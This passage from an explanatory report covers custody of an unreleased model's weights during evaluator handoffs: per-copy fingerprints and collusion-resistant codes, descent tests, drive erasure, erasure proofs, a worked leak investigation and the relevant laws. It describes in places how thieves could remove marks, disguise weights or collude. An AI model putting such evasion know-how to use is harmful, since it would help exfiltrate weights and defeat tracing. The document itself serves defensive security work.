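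None of this stops someone with a removable drive, a case Brown and colleagues exclude from their analysis. Anthropic's 2025 security standard likewise excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Most of an evaluator's technical staff would fit that description. Since EV-07 has no network connection, drives are the main way to get data out of it. The developer can ask the evaluator to block unused ports and export results only on a one-gigabyte drive, but someone who got around both rules would leave no trace in any traffic log.

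### A different mark in each copy

A fingerprint is a hidden mark that is different in each recipient's copy. The developer can use it to identify which copy leaked, but it doesn't prevent leaks.

The most direct method changes the weights themselves very slightly. In simplified form, the developer secretly picks R weights and gives each a random sign sᵢ, either +1 or −1. To store one bit b, also +1 or −1, it changes each chosen weight wᵢ to

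wᵢ + γbsᵢ

where γ is a small number. To read the bit from a leaked copy, it multiplies each chosen weight by its sign and takes the average. The marks all add up to γb, because sᵢ² = 1, while the original weights mostly cancel out. If the weights have standard deviation σ, what remains of them has a typical size of σ/√R. Brown and colleagues set γ to 6σ/√R, six times that noise. With a million chosen weights, each one moves by only 0.6% of a standard deviation.

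Researchers used a method of this kind to store a 128-bit message in one layer of a model, enough to record when and where the copy was made. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second. After training the model further on 1.2 million tokens, they misread fewer than 3% of the raw bits, and error correction recovered the whole message. They didn't test whether the mark could survive deliberate attempts to remove it.

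Reading such a mark requires the leaked files. If a thief keeps the files private and only sells access to the model, the developer has to find the mark in the model's answers. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained models to give particular answers to secret questions. The questions are in ordinary English, so the thief can't easily filter them out. To make the answers sensible but unusual, they set aside the most likely next tokens, which together have 80% of the probability, and picked at random from the three just below them. They taught a model with 8 billion parameters 24,576 of these question-and-answer pairs without much loss of quality, compared with a few hundred for earlier methods.

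An unmarked model will sometimes give the secret answer by chance. If the developer asks M questions, picks each answer from k candidates and claims a match when more than m answers are right, the chance of a false match is at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

With 100 questions, three candidates and a threshold of 60, that probability is less than one in a million. The developer needs many spare questions, though, because using questions to prove a match may reveal them, and other thieves can then block them.

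A developer with many recipients won't want to train a separate copy for each. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a way to avoid this for models in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. In the standard version, each recipient gets a code with 16 positions and four possible symbols at each. The developer trains 64 small adapters once, one for every symbol at every position, and adds the 16 that match a recipient's code to that recipient's copy. When someone types the secret trigger for a position, the adapter for that position steers the router towards an expert that stands for its symbol.

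Liu and colleagues marked 50 copies of each of five open models and read every position correctly, both from the routing and from the weights. Using only the text of the replies and 128 queries per copy, they recovered 234 of 240 complete codes. With output probabilities and 256 queries, they recovered 239. The largest model had 30 billion parameters, about 3% of the size of the checkpoint in the example.

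### What survives changes to the weights

Fine-tuning damages some marks more than others. Nasery and colleagues found that a model that had learned 1,024 secret answers kept 77% of them after ordinary fine-tuning, while one that had learned 8,192 kept a little over 60%. Liu and colleagues could still read at least 98% of code positions from the routing after a short round of fine-tuning.

A leaker may also post a quantised copy, as happened with Miqu. Liu and colleagues still recovered at least 84% of positions from the replies of models quantised to four bits, and more from their weights. The routing marks failed mainly at two or three bits, when the models were nearly useless.

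Removing rarely used experts damaged the marks more. After the researchers deleted a quarter of them in the marked layers, the models worked almost as well as before, but only 69–77% of positions could be recovered from the routing. The full code could still be recovered from the adapters' traces in the remaining weights, so a developer that obtains the leaked files should use both methods.

There is less evidence on merging, in which someone combines the weights of several models. *EverTracer* (2025) describes a fingerprint that survived tests of merging, but calls those tests limited in scope. The fingerprint relies on what the model has memorised, and its developers knew of no systematic study of attacks designed to erase memorised material.

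### When recipients compare their copies

Two recipients with differently marked copies can collude by subtracting one copy from the other to find the weights that differ. Each of those weights must carry part of a mark, and the recipients can average its two values or choose between them. Even the best single-copy fingerprint may not survive this. *BlackCATT* (2026), which studies models that several organisations train together, found that simply marking each copy isn't enough to trace colluders.

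The usual defence is to give recipients overlapping marks. Colluders can't see a mark that all their copies share, so they leave it in place. Nasery and colleagues put each secret question into each copy at random, with probability 0.243. Of 2,048 questions, three colluders will share on average

2,048 × 0.243³ ≈ 29

If the colluders run all three copies and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree, they still give these 29 answers, because all three copies contain them. An innocent recipient's copy contains about seven of the 29. In a test with 2,048 recipients, this scheme nearly always identified at least one of three colluders when the developer used more than 2,048 questions.

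The researchers' guarantee requires a number of questions proportional to 2ᴷKᴷ⁺¹, where K is the number of colluders, so five colluders require about 770 times as many questions as three. The researchers expect large groups to be rare because running K models costs K times as much as running one, but colluders who average their copies into a single model avoid that cost.

Liu and colleagues tested an attack in which colluders average the weights of their copies. With their standard 16-position code, they identified every colluder in groups of up to 20 among 100 recipients, and in groups of up to five among 10,000. An eight-position code with four symbols couldn't reliably identify even a pair among 10,000. Averaging leaves fairly helpful evidence for the investigator, because the averaged weights show how many colluders had each symbol. Colluders who picked pieces from different copies would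 leave less information.

### Tardos's code

In 2008, Gábor Tardos published a code that works however the colluders combine their marks, as long as they can change a mark only where their copies differ. For each position i, the developer secretly chooses a probability pᵢ and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability and otherwise a 0. After a leak, it gives every recipient a score. Wherever the leaked copy has a 1, a recipient who also has a 1 gains √((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ), and a recipient with a 0 loses √(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)). A match on a rare symbol therefore counts for more. An innocent recipient's expected gain at each such position is

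pᵢ√((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) − (1 − pᵢ)√(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = 0

so an innocent person's score stays close to zero. Over m positions, chance typically moves it by about √m. The leaked copy has to take its symbols from the colluders, so their scores rise. With c colluders, each gains an amount roughly proportional to m/c on average. For the guilty to stand out, m/c has to be well above √m, which means that m must grow with c². Tardos's code length is

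m = 100c²⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

where ε is the highest acceptable chance of accusing a given innocent recipient and the brackets mean rounding up. For three colluders and a one-in-a-million chance, ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8, which rounds up to 14, so

m = 100 × 3² × 14 = 12,600 positions

Liu and colleagues generate their codes using Tardos's method, but their longest code has 32 positions, which is too short for his guarantee to apply. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also warns that existing model fingerprints may hold too few bits for codes of this type. It proposes marks that make a merged model unusable. Such marks would be attractive for weights because they could take effect before any leak, but they were designed for models that generate images.

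Two of the language-model methods could store enough bits for the code. A recipient's copy would have a 1 at about half the positions, which would take about 6,300 secret questions, and Nasery and colleagues trained a model to answer far more than that. Brown and colleagues fitted 511 coded bits into one layer, so 25 layers would hold 12,775 if the other layers behave the same way. But Tardos's code assumes that a mark survives wherever all the colluders' copies agree, and a model that forgets nearly 40% of its secret answers after fine-tuning breaks that assumption. Nasery and colleagues leave the combination of fine-tuning and collusion for future work. For now, a developer shouldn't expect a one-in-a-million guarantee against colluding recipients.

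The example has only two outside recipients, which makes the problem much easier. The developer can put one mark in the evaluator's copy, another in the government tester's copy, and a third, absent from its internal copies, in both. If the two recipients collude, they can find the first two marks by comparing files, but not the third. If a leaked copy has only the shared mark, the developer can conclude that the weights probably came from outside and that someone tampered with them.

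BlackCATT points out that colluders also have no reliable way to estimate their chance of being caught, which preserves some deterrence. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) adds a financial penalty by combining fingerprints with collateral. The penalty makes sense for companies that might resell a model, but a spy wouldn't care if the evaluator lost its deposit.

### Does one model derive from another?

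The developer has to establish that the suspect model is its own before looking for a fingerprint. Someone else may have trained a similar model independently, or may be falsely claiming to have leaked a famous one.

If the developer has the suspect files, it can compare the weights directly. Take two tables of n random numbers that have nothing to do with each other. Their correlation will typically be about 1/√n, which is roughly 0.0001 for a table of 8,192 by 8,192. If one table is instead a rounded copy of the other, with errors a tenth as large as the weights, the correlation will be

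1/√(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.995

A thief can disguise the weights so that this comparison fails. In simplified form, part of a model uses two tables A and B only through their product AᵀB. For any invertible table O, the thief can replace A with O⁻ᵀA and B with OB. Every number may change, but the model behaves as before:

(O⁻ᵀA)ᵀ(OB) = AᵀO⁻¹OB = AᵀB

Investigators should therefore compare the products, or undo the disguise first. Brown and colleagues studied the same trick as a defence, in which the developer keeps changing the form of the weights so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. They found that a thief could realign the pieces, and an investigator can realign a disguised copy in the same way. Liu and colleagues read their marks almost perfectly after realigning disguised copies.

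Without the suspected copy's files, the developer can only compare its answers with the original's. This is weaker evidence, because a different model trained on the original's replies could sound very similar without containing any of the stolen weights.

The error rate of these tests is harder to establish. The calculation above treats unrelated weights as random, but real models often share architectures and training data, and some share an ancestor. If the developer built its checkpoint on a public model, another company's model built on the same one may resemble the checkpoint without being copied from it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) includes model provenance and forensics among the areas with unsolved problems.

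A few correct results don't establish a low error rate. Liu and colleagues' test for a mark wrongly flagged none of the unmarked versions of their five models, but a test that wrongly flagged 45% of unmarked models would still have a 5% chance of getting all five right. Before relying on a descent test, the developer should run it on hundreds of models with known histories, including close relatives, and publish how many it misclassified.

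A positive result doesn't identify who leaked the weights, because the evaluator, the government tester and the developer all have copies made from the same checkpoint.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The files are identical | Who leaked them, unless each copy had its own hash |
| Descent test | The model came from the June checkpoint | Which copy it came from |
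| Fingerprint | The model came from the evaluator's copy | Who took it, and whether they worked there |

The developer could make another copy with the evaluator's fingerprint, since it has the original and the secret code. It should delete the marked copy after delivery, and an independent party should control the marking keys. Otherwise an employee of the developer could leak the weights and make the evaluator look guilty.

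### One frozen checkpoint, several marked copies

Fingerprinting each copy conflicts with freezing a checkpoint, because each marked copy has its own hash and none is exactly the model the developer will release.

The developer can deal with the hashes by signing a list that links every copy to the original. With invented values, it might look like this:

| Copy | Manifest hash (shortened) | Made from | Mark |
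|---|---|---|---|
| Original, kept by the developer | 7c41…e09b | | None |
| Evaluator's copy | 2fa8…61d3 | 7c41…e09b | Code 1 |
| Government tester's copy | b690…4c7e | 7c41…e09b | Code 2 |

The receipts then refer to the marked copies, and the evaluator's report gives the hashes of both its marked copy and the original. The developer should record a commitment to the list and the secret codes in the custody log before it sends anything. Otherwise, it could edit the list after a leak and assign the leaked code to whichever recipient it wanted to blame.

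The evaluator still has only the developer's word that the mark is the only difference between the copy and the original. Someone independent, such as an embedded evaluator at the developer, can check this by applying the mark to the original again and comparing the result's hash with the one on the list. As with quantised copies, this works only if the developer has recorded the exact software and settings used.

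Giving the evaluator a separate hash for every tensor in the original would be a simpler check, but it would reveal where the mark is. If the mark is in one layer, every tensor outside that layer will match, and a dishonest employee could then try to remove the mark. The independent checker can see these hashes, but the recipients should get only the result.

The copies may also behave differently. Liu and colleagues compared marked and unmarked versions of their five models on four standard tests. On average, the marked copies kept 96.9% of the original accuracy, but some scores moved much more:

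| Model | Test | Original score | Marked score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Reading comprehension | 45.7% | 38.3% |
| Moonlight | Programming | 55.8% | 49.9% |
| Moonlight | Mathematics | 67.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 | Reading comprehension | 63.8% | 67.3% |

A drop of seven points could put a model below the threshold at which an evaluator would call it dangerous. The developer, or preferably the independent checker, should therefore give the original and each marked copy the same questions before the handoff. Suppose that, out of n questions, the original alone gets x right and the marked copy alone gets y right. The difference in their scores is (x − y)/n, with a standard error of about

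√(x + y)/n

Suppose that on a test of 2,000 questions, only the original model answers 110 of them correctly, and only the marked copy answers another 90 correctly. The original then scores one percentage point higher, with a standard error of 0.7 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. The developer and the evaluator should agree beforehand how large a difference they will accept. If the difference exceeds that limit, the developer can try a weaker mark, or the evaluator can repeat the affected tests on the original at the developer's premises.

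Some marks also interfere with particular tests. A secret question with a trained answer is a backdoor, as Nasery and colleagues acknowledge, and so is a trigger that redirects a router. An evaluator looking for backdoors might spend a week investigating the developer's fingerprint, but if the developer explained the fingerprint, the evaluator's staff would know what to remove. For backdoor testing, the developer should instead mark the model with small direct changes to the weights, which need no trigger.

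## Ending custody and investigating a suspected leak

When the evaluator's custody ends on 23 June, it still has on its premises the encrypted files on the courier's drive and EV-07's disk, along with whatever the testers saved during three weeks of work. The test lead's login to the developer's support system also still works. Someone who stole any of these in July might go unnoticed, because nobody would be using them any more.

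### Closing the evaluator's custody

The developer should start by withdrawing access. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, termination checklists and searches for dormant evaluation accounts. Automatic expiry is the most useful of these because it works even if everyone forgets to revoke access. The developer can give every login for the project an end date of 23 June and refuse EV-07's next renewal, so that its software wipes the key. An evaluator who needs another week should have to sign an amended receipt.

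Before the machine wipes its key, the evaluator exports its results and the machine's own list of the files it has saved. The evaluator has to account for much more than the 250 files it signed for:

| Item | Where it is | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | Courier's drive and EV-07's disk | Erases or destroys the drives |
| Plaintext weights | EV-07's protected memory | Wipes the memory and cuts the power |
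| Fine-tuned and quantised versions | EV-07's disk, encrypted | Destroys their keys, then erases the disk |
| Saved activations | EV-07's disk, encrypted | Same |
| Backups | Possibly another building | Finds and erases each one |
| Replies and test results | Office computers | Keeps what the contract allows |

Saved activations, which can reveal some of the weights, are easy to overlook and can take up more space than the model. In a model with 100 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, one token produces about 1.6 megabytes of activations at two bytes per number, so a million tokens would take up 1.6 terabytes. Backups are harder to find because an automatic system may have copied the disk to another site every night. The receipt should forbid backups of EV-07 from the start.

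Two people then sign a closing statement that lists each item, its hash, how they erased it and when. In the example, they add it to the custody log on 25 June as entry 8. An auditor compares the statement with the log and the machine's list. If EV-07 recorded four fine-tuned versions and the statement lists only three, someone most likely forgot a file, but the evaluator's custody stays open until somebody finds it. The government tester will have to do the same after 30 September.

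### NIST's rules for erasing storage devices

The current US guidance is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which replaced a 2014 version in September 2025. The draft that NIST published that July describes three methods:

| Method | How it works | Whom it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites everything that ordinary commands can reach, or resets the device | Someone with ordinary software |
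| Purge | Uses special erase commands or physical means, and may leave the device reusable | A laboratory with the best current techniques |
| Destroy | Ruins the device, for example by melting or burning it | The same laboratory, and anyone hoping to reuse the device |

Clearing isn't enough for weights, because a solid-state drive has spare memory cells that ordinary commands can't reach. NIST gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical memory, of which the user can reach only 900. The other 124 gigabytes could still hold up to 31 of the checkpoint's weight files after someone had overwritten those 900. People used to overwrite drives as many as 39 times, but NIST advises against this because the extra passes add very little protection. It also warns that shooting a hole through a drive can leave readable pieces.

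Destroying an encryption key makes the encrypted files unreadable and takes a fraction of a second, whatever the size of the drive. NIST's draft accepts this as a way to purge a drive if the owner encrypted all the data before storing it and can erase every copy of the key. A copy kept in a backup or held by another organisation for safekeeping could make the files readable again. NIST (2025) says the final guide clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. According to BitRaser, which sells erasure software, the final guide keeps the warning about keys that are backed up or stored elsewhere.

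This warning applies to the example because the developer's key service still has the keys it sent to EV-07. Even if EV-07 wipes its copy, anyone who steals the developer's copy can decrypt the evaluator's drive. The developer should destroy its copy too. It loses nothing by doing so, since it used separate keys for this handoff and still has the original weights. Anyone who secretly copied the encrypted files in transit then couldn't read them unless the encryption was broken.

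If the evaluator had received plaintext files before encrypting its disk, destroying the key wouldn't be enough, because the spare cells might still contain plaintext. The evaluator would have to purge or destroy the drive. Connolly, in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, reports that the final guide favours destruction for high-security devices that leave the organisation. The evaluator should destroy the drive in any case, because a new one costs little compared with a leading model. Customers who rent cloud storage can't reach the physical drives, so destroying the key may be their only option.

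### Proofs of secure erasure

The developer still has only the evaluator's word that it followed these steps. Software doesn't help much. *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability* (Hao, Clarke and Zorzo, 2014) points out that a deletion program only reports success or failure, and the user has to trust it.

In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Perito and Tsudik proposed a stronger test. A checking computer, the verifier, sends a device enough random data to fill all its writable memory. The device stores all of the data, then sends it back.

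If the device has n bits of memory and secretly keeps s bits of old data, it has room for only n − s bits of the random data. Its memory can then be in at most 2ⁿ⁻ˢ different states, so it can give at most that many different answers. The verifier could have sent any of 2ⁿ strings, so the device's chance of answering correctly is at most

2ⁿ⁻ˢ / 2ⁿ = 2⁻ˢ

A device that keeps just 16 bytes (128 bits) has less than one chance in 10³⁸ of passing. In a less demanding version, without this unconditional guarantee, the device returns a short value computed from the data.

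The proof assumes that the device has a fixed amount of memory, unmodified hardware and no contact with anyone except the verifier. These assumptions are reasonable for the small sensors that Perito and Tsudik had in mind, but less so for a server. Someone could unplug a drive full of weights before the test, or connect a hidden drive to hold the random data in place of EV-07's own disk.

Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues, in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, designed protocols that allow for an outside helper, provided the helper is far away. In the simpler one, the verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks of the stored data and times each reply. A device that is missing a fraction f of the blocks will answer r questions correctly with a probability of about

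(1 − f)ʳ

If 1% of the blocks are missing, the device has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of answering 1,000 questions correctly. A helper could supply the missing blocks, but the question and answer can't travel faster than the speed of light, c, so a helper who replies within a time t can be at most ct/2 away. A solid-state drive may need about 100 microseconds to find a block. The verifier has to allow at least that long, which means a helper could be up to 15 kilometres away. The test would therefore exclude a helper in another country but not a second drive in the same rack.

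Bursuc and colleagues also caution that such a proof isn't a data-erasure tool, because it doesn't show that a laboratory couldn't recover the old data. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* makes the same point about earlier work on these protocols. So the evaluator should still purge or destroy its drives.

Even a perfect proof covers only one machine. If someone had copied the weights to a private drive on 10 June, EV-07 would still pass the test. Nobody can prove that no other copy exists, so the signatories should swear in the closing statement only that they know of none.

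### Forty days after the second handoff

On 3 August, a stranger posts half a terabyte of files on a file-sharing site and claims they are the developer's unreleased model. The evaluator closed its custody in June, and the government tester is still using GT-02. An outside investigator should lead the inquiry, because the developer's staff are among the suspects.

The investigator first downloads the files, hashes them, has the hashes time-stamped, and saves the post and the account details. The developer should then ask the site to remove the files immediately and, in the same message, to keep its upload and login records.

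Every holder, including the developer, then suspends automatic deletion of logs. The government tester also stops its tests, photographs the seals on GT-02 and copies the machine's logs before its authorisation lapses. Some evidence will already be gone. If the evaluator's cameras keep footage for 30 days, the oldest recording dates from 4 July, 11 days after the evaluator's custody ended. The evaluator has also properly destroyed its drives. The contract should therefore require each holder to keep door records and machine logs, which contain no weights, for years after its custody ends.

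Next, the developer files a claim, and three of the five key holders open the checkpoint's entries in the log. Preferably, the accounting firm and the retired judge are two of the three. The entries show when each party could have used the weights:

| Party | Period with usable weights |
|---|---|
| Developer | Since training |
| Evaluator | 2 June, 15:30, to 23 June |
| Government tester | Since 24 June |

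Anyone listed in the table could be the source, because a thief may wait weeks before posting the files. Only evidence that the files were circulating before 24 June would rule out the government tester.

The posted files match none of the hashes in the manifests because someone has quantised them to four bits. The investigator therefore compares the weights themselves, using every checkpoint the developer saved around that time. If the rounding errors are independent of the changes made in training, the average squared difference between the leaked weights and a given checkpoint is

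D = e² + d²

where e is the typical rounding error and d is the typical change in a weight between the leaked version and that checkpoint. For the right checkpoint, d = 0. Suppose e is 10% of the weights' standard deviation, and a checkpoint from a few days later differs by 1%. In units of the weights' variance, D is 0.0100 for the right checkpoint and 0.0101 for the later one. This difference of one part in 100 is easy to detect, because with a trillion weights chance would typically move the average by only about one part in 700,000.

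Here the best match is the frozen June checkpoint.

The investigator then checks the files for fingerprints, using the codes the developer committed to before the handoffs, and finds neither recipient's mark nor the mark their copies share. The files probably came from the developer's unmarked copy, although a skilled thief might have removed the marks from a recipient's copy.

The key service recorded two key releases, one to EV-07 and one to GT-02, each with evidence from the expected chips. A third release would have suggested that someone had decrypted the files on another machine. Its absence is mildly reassuring, but a thief inside the developer wouldn't have needed a key, since the developer has the plaintext.

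EV-07 and GT-02 have no network connection, so the investigator counts their export drives instead. Removing the posted files would have taken 500 exports of one gigabyte each. The evaluator logged 14, and the government tester logged nine. These counts rule out the approved route, but not a smuggled drive.

The developer's network logs show that on 11 July a storage server sent 503 gigabytes, close to the size of the posted files, to an unfamiliar outside address in about seven minutes. The transfer used the account of an engineer who was on holiday.

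On this evidence, the leak very probably came from the developer. The engineer may have taken the weights, but an intruder with a stolen password is at least as likely. The receipts don't cover the developer's own staff, so the investigator couldn't have identified the culprit from them. Without the fingerprints and network logs, the investigator might have spent August questioning the evaluator only because its name was in the record.

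### How other findings would change the conclusion

| Finding | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The files match none of the developer's checkpoints | The post is a bluff, or someone else trained the model | Heavy retraining may have hidden the link |
| They match a version that never left the developer | The developer was the source | Whether an employee or an intruder took them |
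| They contain the evaluator's mark | The evaluator's marked copy leaked | Whether someone took it from the evaluator or the developer |
| They contain the government tester's mark | The government tester's marked copy leaked | Whether someone took it from the tester or the developer |
| They contain only the shared mark | Someone tampered with a recipient's copy, or the recipients colluded | Which recipient was involved |
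| The key service made a third release | Someone misused the service or forged the hardware's evidence | Who did it, and whether that copy is the one online |
| No network log shows a large transfer | The thief used a drive, sent the files slowly or edited the logs | Which site the files came from |

A recipient's mark is weaker evidence if the developer kept a marked copy of its own. Suppose the investigator initially thinks that the evaluator and the developer are equally likely sources and then finds the evaluator's mark. A leak from the evaluator would almost always carry that mark. If a leak from the developer would carry it with probability q, the probability that the evaluator was the source is now

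1 / (1 + q)

If the developer left its marked copy on a shared server, q might be 30%, which gives a probability of 77%. If an independent witness watched the developer delete the copy, q might be 0.1%, and the probability rises to 99.9%. A developer who wants others to believe its accusations should therefore have an independent witness watch the deletion.

### Legal duties to protect weights

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most detailed security terms. A developer that signs it agrees to keep a secure internal register of every device and location where it stores unreleased weights, control access to those devices, and encrypt the weights in storage and transport, or to use other measures that achieve the same goals. It also agrees to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that its model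 was involved. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to protect them adequately and report serious incidents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. Illinois passed a law in July with substantially the same core requirements as California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

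Accounts of the Illinois law differ on when its rules about weights begin. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many duties start in 2028. Nee writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that developers need safeguards for weights from 2027. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty to publish and follow a security framework starts on 1 January 2028.

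Illinois and California law require developers to report the theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer would not have to report the files posted on 3 August unless someone got hurt. If that happened months later, the developer would have 72 hours to report it in Illinois and 15 days in California, or 24 hours in either state if there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

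| Source of the duty | Protection of weights | Deadline for reporting stolen weights | Custody record for transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Register of locations, access controls, encryption | 5 days | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | Published security framework | 15 days, if someone is hurt | Not required |
| Illinois's Act | Published security framework, from 2028 | 72 hours, if someone is hurt | Not required |
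| Contract | Whatever the parties agree | Whatever the parties agree | Only if the contract requires one |

The Code's register comes closest to a custody record, but it lists only where copies are and leaves out who handed them to whom. The state laws could make a custody record binding indirectly, because they penalise developers that break their own frameworks. If an Illinois developer promised in its framework to take signed receipts and then didn't, it could face a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

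The Illinois duties fall on the company that trained the model, so an evaluator that lost its copy would not break this law by doing so. Handing over a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so it doesn't trigger the report that the Act requires when a developer deploys a new model. For the annual compliance audits that begin in 2028, the Act lets developers require auditors to work on site and forbid them to copy or keep material, so it gives auditors no right to take the weights away.

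### Contracts and compensation

The developer has to put anything stricter in its contracts. Hurel and colleagues recommend clauses on destroying data, ending access and reporting breaches. They found no shared international standard for outside access, so the parties must set their own deadlines. For example, a contract could require the evaluator to sign its closing statement within two working days of the end date and report a suspected leak within 24 hours, without waiting for proof. It could also require the evaluator to keep its logs for ten years and give an independent investigator access after a claim. The developer should also have to notify the evaluator of its own leaks, so an innocent evaluator doesn't spend weeks under suspicion.

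Compensation works much better for lost mail than for leaked weights. A sender who loses a gold coin can buy another with USPS's payment, but no payment can make leaked weights secret again. The people harmed by a leak may also have no contract with anyone who held the weights. Fines under the Illinois Act go into a state fund, and the Act gives victims no right to sue under it but leaves their other legal remedies in place.

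A contract could make the evaluator liable for the whole loss, but the evaluator probably couldn't pay. If a leak cost the developer $1 billion and the evaluator had $20 million, the developer would recover at most 2%. Raising the penalty beyond what the evaluator could pay wouldn't make it more careful, and the risk of bankruptcy might stop good evaluators from accepting the work. A government tester might refuse any liability.

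Smaller fixed payments for breaches that an auditor can detect would be more useful. The evaluator might owe a set amount for an unlogged copy, a late closing statement or a late report of a missing drive, whether or not the weights leaked. It could afford these payments, which would give it a reason to correct mistakes before anyone exploited them. The developer should owe a similar amount if it fails to delete a marked copy or withholds its own logs from the investigator.
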